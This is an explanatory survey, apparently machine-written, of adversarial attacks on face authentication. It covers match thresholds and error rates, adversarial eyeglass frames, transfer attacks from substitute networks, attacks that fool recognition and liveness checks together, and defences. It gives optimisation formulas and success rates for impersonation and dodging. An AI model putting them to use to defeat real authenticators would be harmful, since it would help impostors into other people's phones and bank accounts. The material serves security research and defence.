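# Adversarial attacks on face authentication: why a face is an unusual credential and how face recognition fails

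## How a face authenticator decides, and how that differs from classifying a picture

A face authenticator grants access or confirms an identity by comparing a person's face with a stored reference. Phones use one to unlock the screen, banks to open accounts for customers they never meet, and border gates to check that a traveller is the person named in the passport. The reference is created at enrolment, when the owner of a new phone looks into its camera or a bank's app reads the portrait from an identity document. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make the authenticator give a wrong answer. The attacker may want to pass as a specific other person (impersonation) or to avoid being recognised (dodging).

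A face is an unusual credential. A password must match exactly, but no two photographs of one person are identical, so a face authenticator has to accept anything that comes close enough. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on the testing work of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also rates a face as easy to steal. Pictures can be found on social media and corporate websites or taken at weddings, at conferences and in the street. Fingerprints and irises are much harder to copy. Because other people can easily get a picture of a face, security depends on how well the system compares faces and whether it can tell a live person from a copy.

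### One login, step by step

When a bank customer holds up her phone to log in, software first finds her face in the camera image and draws a box around it (detection). It then rotates and scales the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in standard positions (alignment). *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which presents a training method for face recognition, used five facial points to align each face and cropped it to 112 by 112 pixels. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that alignment raised the accuracy of an earlier model, FaceNet, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two thirds of the errors.

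A neural network now turns the square into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the face. ArcFace's embeddings have 512 numbers, scaled to a fixed length, so that every face becomes a point on the surface of a sphere in 512 dimensions. The bank holds another such list, the template, from the day the customer enrolled. To compare the new embedding *a* with the template *b*, the system usually computes their cosine similarity:

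$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\cos\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between the two lists when each is drawn as an arrow from the centre of the sphere. The similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the similarity reaches a threshold τ, the system accepts the customer. Otherwise, she tries again or types a password.

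Some systems keep a picture instead of an embedding. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), a rulebook from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that certifies login products, also counts the face image on a passport chip as a biometric reference. For remote identity checks, the reference is the portrait on the customer's document, which the software photographs or reads by radio from the chip. The network then has to embed two images during the check, both supplied by the customer.

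All of this is verification, which compares one face with one claimed identity (1:1). An office door that opens without a badge needs identification, which searches for the face among everyone enrolled (1:N). Both can use the same embeddings, but the risk of error is very different.

### What the threshold fixes

Two error rates describe a threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, and Grother calls the choice of threshold a matter of policy for the system's owner. Good algorithms can keep both rates fairly low. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022) reports that five leading algorithms, set to an FMR of 1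 in 10,000, wrongly rejected only about 0.2% of pairs of police photographs showing the same person.

A threshold is meaningful only within its own system. Grother ran several algorithms on two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from the company Idemia gave a score of 6,803.72, and a 2025 one from Paravision gave 0.4118. Both scores indicated a strong match, because fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs of strangers would score as high on the same algorithm. A 2014 algorithm gave the pair 2,521, a score that nearly half of all pairs of strangers would reach. NIST therefore warns that thresholds depend on the developer, the algorithm and often the version, and that nobody should read a similarity score as a probability.

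To set a threshold, an engineer scores many pairs of different people and picks the score that only the permitted fraction of pairs exceeds. The threshold depends on the pictures used. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) found that one network needed a threshold of 0.402 for whole images and 0.288 for cropped faces, because shared background and framing make photographs of different people look more alike. The study's 500 calibration images form 124,750 pairs, but the effective sample is smaller because the pairs are not independent. A threshold for an FMR of 1 in 10,000 would depend on only the dozen or so highest-scoring pairs.

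### Training on some faces to compare others

The network that makes the embeddings learns its job as a classifier. Deng and colleagues trained on collections such as one with 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, and the task was to say which of those people each image showed. In the final layer every person has a direction of their own on the sphere, which acts as a centre for their images. For an image of person *y*, with angle θ_y to the right centre and θ_j to each wrong one, the training procedure minimises

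$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

with a scale *s* of 64 and a margin *m* of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. Without the margin this is the standard loss for classifiers, and an image counts as correctly sorted as soon as its own centre is the nearest, by however little. The margin makes the task artificially harder. An image 30 degrees from its own centre has a cosine of 0.87, but the loss treats it as if it stood at 59 degrees, with a cosine of 0.52. To win, its own centre must be nearer than every other by at least 29 degrees. Training therefore pulls the images of one person into a tight bundle and pushes the bundles of different people apart. The typical angle between an image and its own centre falls from about 90 degrees at the start, when everything points in random directions, to about 30 at the end.

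The gap matters because engineers then discard the final layer, with its 85,000 names, and keep only the part that produces embeddings. The bank's customers were almost certainly not in the training set. Deng and colleagues argue that the standard loss separates the people in the training set well enough but leaves too little room between them for anyone else. Engineers add the margin in the hope that learning tight, well-spaced bundles for 85,000 people will produce similar bundles for everyone else, and in ordinary use this has worked very well.

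### Adversarial examples, for labels and for faces

An ordinary image classifier picks one label from a fixed list. Given a photograph *x* of a panda, it computes a score for every animal on the list and returns the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an altered picture *x̃* that looks the same to a person but gets a different, wrong label. In the notation of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), the difference ‖*x* − *x̃*‖ is very small.

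The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible change to a picture could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with different designs or training data, so an attacker who cannot see inside a system may be able to practise on another. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the weakness mainly to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. A 112-by-112 colour image consists of 37,632 numbers. Random noise changes some in ways that raise a given score and others in ways that lower it, so the effects mostly cancel. An attacker who knows how each number affects the score can change them all so that their effects add up, shifting the score by a large amount even though no single change is visible.

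A face embedding network is the same kind of function, so it has the same weakness. What surrounds the network is different. An authenticator accepts a face image *x* against a reference image *r* when

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x),f(r)\big)\ge\tau$$

where *f* is the network. There is no list of labels in this rule, and no output that stands for the customer. Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, point out that general object recognition has no notion of enrolment at all, whereas face systems build their templates from people who generally played no part in training. An attacker on a face authenticator accordingly aims at a position in the embedding space (a feature-space attack) where an attacker on a classifier aims at a label.

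The reference *r* is also an input. An animal classifier stores what it has learned about pandas in its weights, so an attacker must tamper with the training data or the model to change it. A face authenticator takes in a new reference whenever somebody enrols, often from that person's phone with no official present. An attacker who can influence *r* may not need to fool the network. If the impostor's photograph is on file under the victim's name, the network will correctly match it to a new picture of the impostor.

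The owner of a face authenticator can also adjust its threshold, τ, an option that a classifier with a fixed list of labels lacks. A stricter τ makes impersonation harder but dodging easier, since a dodger only has to push the score below τ. This asymmetry can distort research as well as products. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* re-ran two published methods for altering photographs so that they match somebody else. With a threshold suited to the way the images were prepared, their results fell by about half, from 30.2 to 14.1 and from 31.6 to 14.7. Any claimed success rate for an attack on face recognition should therefore include the threshold used.

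An attacker who only wants a classifier with a thousand labels to be wrong can succeed with any of 999 labels, while an impersonator who wants a particular customer's money has to be accepted as that customer. This makes the impersonator's job harder, but his picture often doesn't have to look innocent. A change only needs to be invisible if somebody is looking, and a phone lock or a remote bank check may have no human observer.

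### Impostors who are not trying

FMR is measured by comparing pictures of different people, none of whom tried to resemble anyone else, though vendors often quote it as a measure of security. Testers used to call these comparisons "impostor trials". The international vocabulary standard that the FIDO Alliance quotes now uses "non-mated comparison trials" instead, and states that the trials "do not accurately model operational system behaviour in the presence of impostors". FIDO's drafters ran into the same problem in 2017 and replaced "active impostor attempt" in their rules with "zero-effort impostor attempt". Using FMR to measure security is like rating a lock by how often a stranger's house key happens to turn it, which is useful to know but doesn't show how well the lock resists picking. The rate at which deliberate fakes get through has its own name and is tested separately.

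For strangers who try their luck, the arithmetic is simple. If each attempt has a chance FMR of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^k$$

At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, an impostor has about a 0.05% chance, or 1 in 2,000, of being accepted within five attempts. That is the same as the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN in five tries. Apple devices require the passcode after five failed matches, according to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone with Face ID at less than 1 in 1 million, or up to 1 in 500,000 if the owner has enrolled two appearances.

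For small numbers, the formula is close to *k* × FMR. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) uses that product as a rough ceiling for an impostor who makes no effort, with 5, 10 and 30 attempts. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, thirty attempts would give 0.3%. This ceiling is the baseline for attackers who choose their faces with care, such as those who look for a "master face" that resembles many people at once. According to the study, no earlier attack of that kind had beaten the zero-effort impostor under its conditions.

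Searching is far riskier than verifying, because each enrolled person is another chance for a false match. If *N* people are enrolled, someone who is not among them matches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*.

| People enrolled | FMR | Chance that an outsider matches someone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1% |

A threshold that is good enough for unlocking a phone would be useless on the door of a large office. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats. At an FMR of 1 in a million, one innocent visitor in 2,000 sets off an alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alarms. The usual remedy is a higher threshold, but then the system misses more of the real cheats. Multiplying the FMR by the length of the list doesn't work for some search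 algorithms, because their false alarms stay roughly constant as the list grows. Their error rate has to be measured directly.

### Twins, relatives and uneven error rates

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that one FMR fits everybody. Dependence between attempts does little harm, because a stranger who tries five times presents the same face each time. His later attempts add less risk than the formula allows, and *k* × FMR remains an upper limit however closely the attempts are related. Assuming one FMR for everybody is more harmful, because an average over random pairs of people can be wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands for a particular attacker and account owner.

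Identical twins are the extreme case. Hanaoka and colleagues compared 5,938 images from 698 pairs of twins, most of them photographed at twin festivals. They set each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 in a general population. The ranges below are for the five leading algorithms.

| Pair compared | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Unrelated people of the same sex | 0.01% |
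| Fraternal twins of different sex | 3% to 16% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78% to 85% |
| Identical twins | over 99% |

The figures for fraternal twins rest on few images, since about nine in ten of the festival photographs showed identical twins, but the pattern is hardly in doubt. Algorithms that had improved on ordinary photographs had not improved on twins, and the handful that did tell identical twins apart also failed to match two photographs of the same twin. Raising the threshold does not help, because a threshold high enough to reject twins would also reject the rightful owners. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest looking at skin texture, but this needs more detail than most networks take in, because many shrink or compress the picture for speed and lose the pores. In June 2026, Grother still listed twins as an open problem. Twins and other multiples made up 3.2% of US births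 in 2022. Apple warns that false matches are also more likely between siblings who look alike and among children under 13.

Unrelated people differ too. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* tracks how the FMR of each algorithm it tests varies by age, sex and region of birth, with the threshold fixed to give 3 in 100,000 overall. The comparisons use good portraits and pair people of the same sex, age group and region, as a careful impostor would. Grother showed the results for one 2023 algorithm:

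| Group | FMR within the group |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

At these rates, the formula for five attempts gives five young Polish men about a 0.03% chance of getting into the phone of a sixth. With the same phone, software and threshold, the chance is nearly 7% for five elderly Nigerian women trying the phone of a sixth.

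These false matches arise because similarity scores are higher across one whole group than another, so a common threshold produces more false matches in the first group. Poor photography does not explain them, since bad lighting mostly causes false rejections and these false matches appear in pristine images. NIST names thin coverage of a group in the training data as a possible cause, which fits Grother's observation that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. If that is the cause, the fault can be repaired. Buyers can already choose algorithms in which it is smaller. Anatomy limits how well an algorithm can tell twins apart, but that limit does not obviously apply to differences between groups.

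In a search, the number of false matches depends on how many people from each group are on the list, as well as on each group's FMR. Grother gives a hypothetical list of 20,000 people from one group, whose FMR is 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, whose FMR is 1 in 10 million, and assumes no false matches between the groups. A thousand searches from each group would produce about 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger.

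A published false match rate (FMR) holds for the kind of picture the testers used. Grother shows that very small, blurred faces can score high when compared with strangers' faces, and that FMR can rise as the head turns away from the camera.

### Where an attacker can reach

Everything so far concerns people who present their own faces to a working camera, but a determined attacker has more options. *Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems* (Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva, 2023) reviews 233 papers and sorts the attacks into five groups by target: the image presented, the template, the model, the hardware, or the transmission and storage of data. It notes that some of the most severe threats don't require great technical skill. The table below follows the path of a login and adds two targets that matter particularly for authenticators, the score the system returns and the record made at enrolment.

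| Point of attack | What the attacker does | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| The face shown | Holds a photo, screen or mask up to the camera, or wears something that changes the embedding (presentation attack) | The check for a live, genuine face, or the embedding |
| The camera channel | Feeds in false images behind the camera (injection attack) | Trust that the picture came from a sensor |
| The model | Alters an image so that the network gives it the wrong embedding, or tampers with the training | The embedding |
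| The returned score | Learns from the similarity scores what an acceptable face looks like | The secrecy of the comparison |
| The stored template | Rebuilds a usable face from it (template inversion), or swaps it for another | Protection of stored data |
| The enrolment record | Gets a false portrait on file, or a blend of two people (a morph) | The identity check at enrolment |

Of these, the attack on the model is the textbook adversarial example. Any classifier can leak scores, but a face authenticator's scores reveal information about a credential. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) reconstructed faces that look unlike their targets to people but still pass very strict thresholds, in some cases scoring higher than two real photographs of the same person.

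## Printed eyeglass frames: adversarial examples worn on the face

The first adversarial examples were computer files, so their makers could set every pixel that reached the network. A person standing in front of a camera cannot do this. In October 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues showed in *Accessorize to a Crime* that a person could wear an adversarial example. They printed a coloured pattern on glossy paper, stuck it to the front of a pair of glasses and photographed the wearer. A face recognition network identified one wearer, a 41-year-old man, as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his photographs.

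### The 2016 experiment

The team attacked three neural networks. Other researchers had built the first, which could name 2,622 celebrities. It was little use for testing real glasses, because no celebrity was available to wear them and the network would misname anyone else even without an attack. The team therefore made the other two networks by retraining the last part of the first on about 40 photographs per person. One learned to name ten people, five of them from the laboratory, and the other learned 140 celebrities and three members of the team. The new networks named about 97% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

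All three networks were classifiers. For a picture *x*, each returned a probability for every person on its list and answered with the most likely name. To impersonate person *t*, the attacker looks for a change δ to the picture that minimises the network's loss for *t*'s name:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{loss}\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

The loss is low when the network assigns a high probability to *t*. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. To dodge recognition, the attacker instead raises the loss for his own name. Both are white-box attacks, because the attacker needs the network's internals to work out how each pixel affects the loss.

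The method almost always worked on digital image files. When the attackers could change the whole face, they succeeded every time with changes too small to see, averaging 1.7 units per pixel. Such changes would not survive in the physical world, because printing and scanning a pattern altered each pixel by an average of 22.9 units, over 13 times as much.

The researchers therefore confined the change to a pair of glasses covering about 6.5% of the picture, where they could alter the colours as strongly as they liked. They also looked for a single pattern that worked on a whole set *X* of photographs of the wearer, so that it would tolerate small changes in pose and expression. Two penalties kept the pattern smooth and printable:

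$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{x\in X}\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)+\kappa_1\,TV(\delta)+\kappa_2\,NPS(\delta)$$

*TV*, the total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(\delta)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i+1,j})^2+(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i,j+1})^2}$$

Cameras capture abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels poorly, so a pattern that relied on them would lose its effect. The non-printability score, *NPS*, multiplies each pixel's distances from all the colours the printer can produce, so the product is close to zero if the pixel is near any one of them. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weight of each penalty.

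Three of the authors then wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression. The team took 30 to 50 photographs per session. The table's last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence also passed 0.85 for the ten-person network or 0.90 for the larger one.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Person impersonated | Impersonation | With minimum confidence |
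|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Man, 41 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | Woman, 24 | 97% | A male co-author | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | Man, 24 | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | Man, 41 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Woman, 24 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | Man, 24 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The younger man needed larger frames to fool the ten-person network. He was the only one of the ten who wore glasses in the training pictures, and the authors suspect the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

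Dodging worked for every wearer, but impersonation depended heavily on the pair of wearer and target. When the system required a minimum confidence, two of the six impersonations succeeded in every photograph and two in none. Six pairs are too few to show what makes a target difficult. Photographs from one session also resemble each other, so a rate of 100% describes one wearer and one target in one room. Sharif and colleagues also wanted the glasses to be inconspicuous, but left it to later studies to find out whether bystanders would notice them. In *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues made more glasses that worked for both dodging and impersonation when worn.

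The 2016 paper also describes an attack on Face++, a commercial service, which was trained on the same ten people. This test used only edited image files. The attack used the confidence scores that Face++ returned as a guide. All four impersonations succeeded, each taking an average of between 25 and 134 queries.

### A network that must always name somebody

A classifier with ten names and no minimum confidence assigns one of those names to every face, including strangers' faces. Every possible picture therefore falls in the region of someone on the list, and an impersonator only has to move his picture into the target's region. Longer lists seem to make this harder. In tests on edited image files, every impersonation with the glasses succeeded against the two smaller networks, compared with 92% against the network with 2,622 names. The researchers' explanation is that other people's regions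 can lie between the attacker and his target.

A face authenticator has no list of names, so it has no output corresponding to the victim that an attacker could raise. Most of the embedding space is also not close to anyone's template.

### Aiming at an embedding

The attacker's solution is to replace the name with a picture. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition against many kinds of attack, write the impersonator's problem in a form equivalent to

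$$\min_{\delta}\ 1-\cos\big(f(x+M\delta),\,f(v)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

*f* is now the network that produces embeddings, and *v* is a photograph of the victim. The mask *M* marks the pixels that the attacker may change, and ε limits how much they may change. For invisible noise, *M* covers the whole picture and ε is small, while for glasses, *M* covers only the frames and ε is large.

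Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*, minimise the squared distance between the two embeddings instead, after scaling both to length one. This amounts to the same thing, because for such embeddings *a* and *b*

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=2-2\cos\theta$$

The attacker succeeds once his similarity to the stored template reaches the threshold τ, so he does not have to match the victim's embedding exactly. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* found a threshold of 0.288 suitable for one network and cropped faces. At that threshold, the attacker's embedding can still be 73 degrees away from the template.

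The impersonator also doesn't need the template itself, because any reasonable photograph of the victim has an embedding near it, and that embedding can serve as *v*. He needs only a portrait and a network that works enough like the authenticator's, whereas an attack on the 2016 classifiers required a victim the network had been trained to recognize.

A dodger maximises the same quantity, with a picture of himself as *v*, and succeeds when the similarity falls below τ. Dodging is usually easier than impersonation, because a dodger can leave the region that the system accepts as him in any direction, while an impersonator has to enter the region accepted as one particular person. If the threshold gives a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, only one stranger in 1,000 falls into that region by chance.

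Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, found this difference in a competition to build recognition systems that could withstand edited pictures. They used two of the attack methods for both dodging and impersonation. Against the winning system, one method succeeded in 41% of dodging attempts and 20% of impersonation attempts, and the other in 14% and 6%. Dodging also succeeded more often against every other entry except the weakest, which made so many mistakes on ordinary pictures that little can be learned about attacks from its results.

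### Practising on a substitute

An attacker rarely has a copy of the network inside a bank's app, but he can compute the change on a substitute network (a surrogate) and hope it transfers to the real one. Tong and colleagues measured how much he would have to know for this to work.

They tested five systems: VGGFace, FaceNet and three sizes of network trained with the ArcFace method. For one series of experiments, they turned each into a classifier for the same 100 people. The simulated attacker knew the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), its training data, both or neither. When he didn't know the architecture, he developed the attack using the other four networks together. The table gives average success rates over the five systems, calculated from the published figures.

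| Change to the picture | Goal | Knows neither | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise everywhere | Dodging | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Faint noise everywhere | Impersonation | 16% | 22% | 58% | 97% |
| Glasses | Dodging | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Glasses | Impersonation | 1% | 1% | 8% | 82% |

The bottom row matters most for an authenticator. An attacker with full knowledge could impersonate a chosen person with glasses four times out of five, but one who knew neither the architecture nor the training data almost never could. When the attacker knew only the training data, practising on several substitute networks at once, rather than on the best single one, raised the average dodging rate from 43% to 79% with noise, but only from 8% to 13% with glasses.

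Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing the training data. The classifier experiments probably exaggerate this difference. An attacker without the training data still practised on other photographs of the same 100 people. The researchers also started each classifier from a published, already trained network. If the attacker's copy started from the same network, as the description suggests, it began with the same trained weights as the target, as well as the same architecture.

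A smaller comparison avoids this problem. The researchers took two versions of FaceNet with the same architecture but different training data, and noise made using one evaded recognition by the other 94% of the time. Between ArcFace networks of different sizes, trained on the same data, the rate was only about 50%. This supports their conclusion for noise, but not for stickers, which transferred poorly whether the networks shared an architecture or training data, or for patterned face masks, which transferred well in both cases.

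### Are systems that compare strangers more vulnerable?

A face recognition system is closed-set if everyone it will be asked to recognise was in its training data, and open-set if it also has to compare people who weren't in that data. Phone locks and bank apps are open-set. Tong and colleagues report that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones, which would be a problem for face authentication.

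Their main evidence is a test of dodging by an attacker who knew neither the architecture nor the training data, and it covers two systems, VGGFace and FaceNet. Glasses, stickers and face masks succeeded in 13% to 79% of attempts on the open-set versions and 1% to 30% on the closed-set versions. With faint noise the result went the other way:

| System | Noise, open-set | Noise, closed-set |
|---|---|---|
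| VGGFace | 26% | 40% |
| FaceNet | 55% | 83% |

In a second experiment, which covered all five systems, the attacker had full knowledge but had to use one pattern for a batch of different faces. For batches of 20, glasses dodged the largest ArcFace network 65% of the time in its open-set version and 2% in its closed-set version. Most other combinations of attack and system also had higher success rates for the open-set version. Noise against FaceNet was again an exception, succeeding 2% of the time for open-set and 21% for closed-set.

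The closed-set and open-set systems also had different tasks. The closed-set networks had learned each person from 150 photographs and had to pick the best match among 100 names. The open-set networks had one reference photograph of someone not in their training data, and the similarity had to pass a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Dodging a match with one photograph would be easier for any attacker than dodging a label learned from 150. A looser threshold would have made dodging harder. Tong and colleagues also define success as one minus accuracy, so a genuine pair that the open-set system would have rejected without the attack counts as a successful attack.

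The experiments are good evidence that accessories can let a wearer evade a system that holds a single reference picture. They do not show that open-set recognition is weaker in general, and they provide even less evidence about impersonation. When the attacker had to design the attack on a substitute model, impersonation attempts with glasses, stickers and masks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time against the open-set systems.

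### From edited files to cameras

All of these figures come from digital images onto which Tong and colleagues drew the glasses and masks. They regard the results as an upper limit on what real objects could achieve, because a real object must also work despite the effects of printing, lighting and movement.

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers on attacks that take place in front of the camera. Besides glasses, researchers have tried stickers, hats, masks, infrared lamps and patterns of visible light projected onto the face. With projected light, the attacker has nothing to wear or remove, but needs special equipment and controlled surroundings.

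The survey cites 26 papers for tests under laboratory conditions. Researchers usually photograph someone wearing the object and pass the picture to a recognition network or a commercial service. The services tested include Face++, Microsoft Azure, Clarifai, Baidu, Tencent and Aliyun. Uploading a photograph to such a service tests the face comparison but not the camera or the liveness check of a finished product.

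The survey lists only four papers as tests of complete products under uncontrolled conditions. The products include the iPhone 11, the Samsung Galaxy S10, the Xiaomi Redmi K20 Pro and the payment app Alipay. A product's inclusion means only that somebody tried to attack it, not that the attack worked.

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for stripes and chevrons that would stop recognition when painted on any face. They optimised the colours, widths and angles on some networks and tested the patterns on ten, first with computer-generated pictures of painted faces and then with 1,120 photographs of 20 volunteers. The best pattern cut average accuracy to 26% in the simulation but left it at 80% on real faces.

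| Real faces | Average accuracy over ten networks |
|---|---|
| No paint | 99.5% |
| Random pattern | 94.9% |
| Best striped pattern in colours from a restricted range | 82.8% |
| Best pattern overall | 80.2% |

Paint of any kind therefore lowered average accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and careful design lowered it by another 15. Accuracy fell to 49% on one version of FaceNet but stayed above 90% on all three transformers, a newer type of network. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, which helps recognition, so the pattern might work better against a street camera.

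Several volunteers also said Face ID wouldn't unlock their phones while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues did not measure this but suggest that a strict threshold may explain it. Dodging defeats a surveillance camera, but a phone lock that fails to recognize its owner fails safely, because the owner only has to enter the passcode.

### Fooling the recogniser and the liveness check together

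Most authenticators also check whether the camera sees a live face, so an impersonator has to pass the recognition and liveness tests at once. The 2016 glasses and most later attacks were designed to fool recognition alone. This is a serious limitation, because an adversarial picture that is printed or shown on a screen contains traces of the printing or display that a liveness model is trained to detect.

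Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in a revised paper that kept its 2024 title, measured the problem and proposed a way around it. They started with photographs of fake faces, which a liveness check should reject, and tried to make each one pass as a live picture of somebody else. Eight existing attack methods fooled the recognition networks in 21% to 44% of attempts, but fooled both recognition and the liveness check in at most 1.5%.

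The new method minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda_f L_f(x+\delta)+\lambda_g L_g(x+\delta)$$

*L_f* falls as the picture's embedding approaches the victim's, and *L_g* falls as the liveness model scores the picture as more likely to be live. With fixed weights, one loss tends to dominate, so the attack gets past one check but does worse on the other. The researchers therefore adjust the weights at every step according to how quickly each loss is falling. They also steer the signals in the networks' middle layers, because a change tuned only to a substitute network's final output often fails on a different network.

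This combination fooled both models in 27% to 29% of attempts when the liveness model was AMEL. Without balancing the weights, the rate was 14% to 15%. When the liveness model was IADG, the combination fooled both models in 53% to 59% of attempts, but the attackers appear to have practised on IADG itself, so the AMEL figures are a better guide to an unknown system.

These rates are high given that the recognition networks were also unknown to the attackers. But Zhou and colleagues edited files and passed them straight to the models. On a phone, an attacker would have to bypass the camera to insert the file, or print it and hope that the change survived. Existing defences still treat physical fakes and digital edits as separate tasks (Face Anti-Spoofing Workshop, 2025), so a system built to spot screens and masks may miss an edited file.

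### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training is the best-known defence. The engineer attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it the right answer for each altered picture:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{loss}\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the most damaging change to a picture of person *y*, and the outer part adjusts the weights *w* to reduce the damage. The network learns to resist the kinds of changes used in training, but may not resist others. Tong and colleagues retrained their five classifiers with coloured rectangles placed on the faces. Afterwards, VGGFace still recognised more than 70% of faces with adversarial glasses or stickers, but patterned face masks succeeded over 70% of the time against every network except FaceNet. Retraining FaceNet cut the success of masks against it from 100%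 to 24%, but helped much less against glasses and stickers.

Adversarial training can also badly reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. The 2025 competition measured this with the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Guessing gives 50%. On unaltered pictures, the one entry that used adversarial training had an equal error rate of 39%, compared with 4% for the winner. Tremoço and colleagues attributed much of this poor result to how the team applied the method, so it is a warning of what can go wrong rather than a typical outcome. Still, the joint attack on recognition and liveness fooled three adversarially trained recognition networks more often than three ordinary ones, in 63% to 74% of attempts compared with 56% to 61%.

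The winning team used an older network and blurred each picture before comparing it. Blurring removes fine noise, and gradient-based attacks succeeded in 6% to 41% of attempts. Blurring did little against cruder damage, such as a grid of black lines over the face, which defeated recognition 71% of the time, or corruption of the most significant part of each pixel value, which did so 82% of the time. Such damage can only help someone dodge recognition, and a human guard would notice it at once. All the attacks edited image files, and they targeted the teams' own models rather than commercial products.

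Another option is to leave the recogniser unchanged and reject suspicious pictures. The competition's best detector missed only 0.2% of the altered pictures but wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean ones. The best recognition algorithms wrongly reject about 0.2% of good photographs, so adding this detector could turn away more than ten times as many legitimate customers. Another detector flagged only 0.4% of clean pictures but missed 9% of the altered ones.

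A defender can look for the glasses or stickers themselves. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *RADAP*, train a network to outline suspicious patches, then cover those patches and compare the rest of the face. They also train the recogniser on partly covered faces so that it can cope with the gaps, and they report slightly better accuracy on clean pictures than without the defence. The defence is weaker if the patch-finding network leaks, because an attacker can then design a pattern that fools both it and the recogniser. Liu and colleagues try to limit this by altering the outlined areas before covering them.

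Certified defences replace testing with proof. Suppose an engineer can prove that changing a picture by at most ε moves its embedding by at most *L*ε. An impostor whose unaltered face has similarity *s* to the victim starts at a distance of √(2 − 2*s*) from the template, and the system accepts him only within √(2 − 2τ). No change of size ε can get him in if

$$\sqrt{2-2s}-L\varepsilon>\sqrt{2-2\tau}$$

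For an impostor with a similarity of 0 and a threshold of 0.3, the guarantee holds if *L*ε is below 0.23. Ordinary training does not keep *L* small, and reducing it usually lowers accuracy, because the network also responds less to the small differences between similar faces.

This kind of proof doesn't help against glasses, which let the attacker change a few pixels by any amount. Some patch defences instead assume a limit on the area the attacker can change. PatchCleanser, for example, covers different parts of a picture in turn and checks whether the answer stays the same. Liu and colleagues note that such methods work well on small patches but have difficulty with large ones, and that most patch defences focus on image classification. To use this approach, a face authenticator would need the similarity to stay on the same side of the threshold whichever part was covered, and a cover large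 enough to hide a pair of glasses also hides the eyes.

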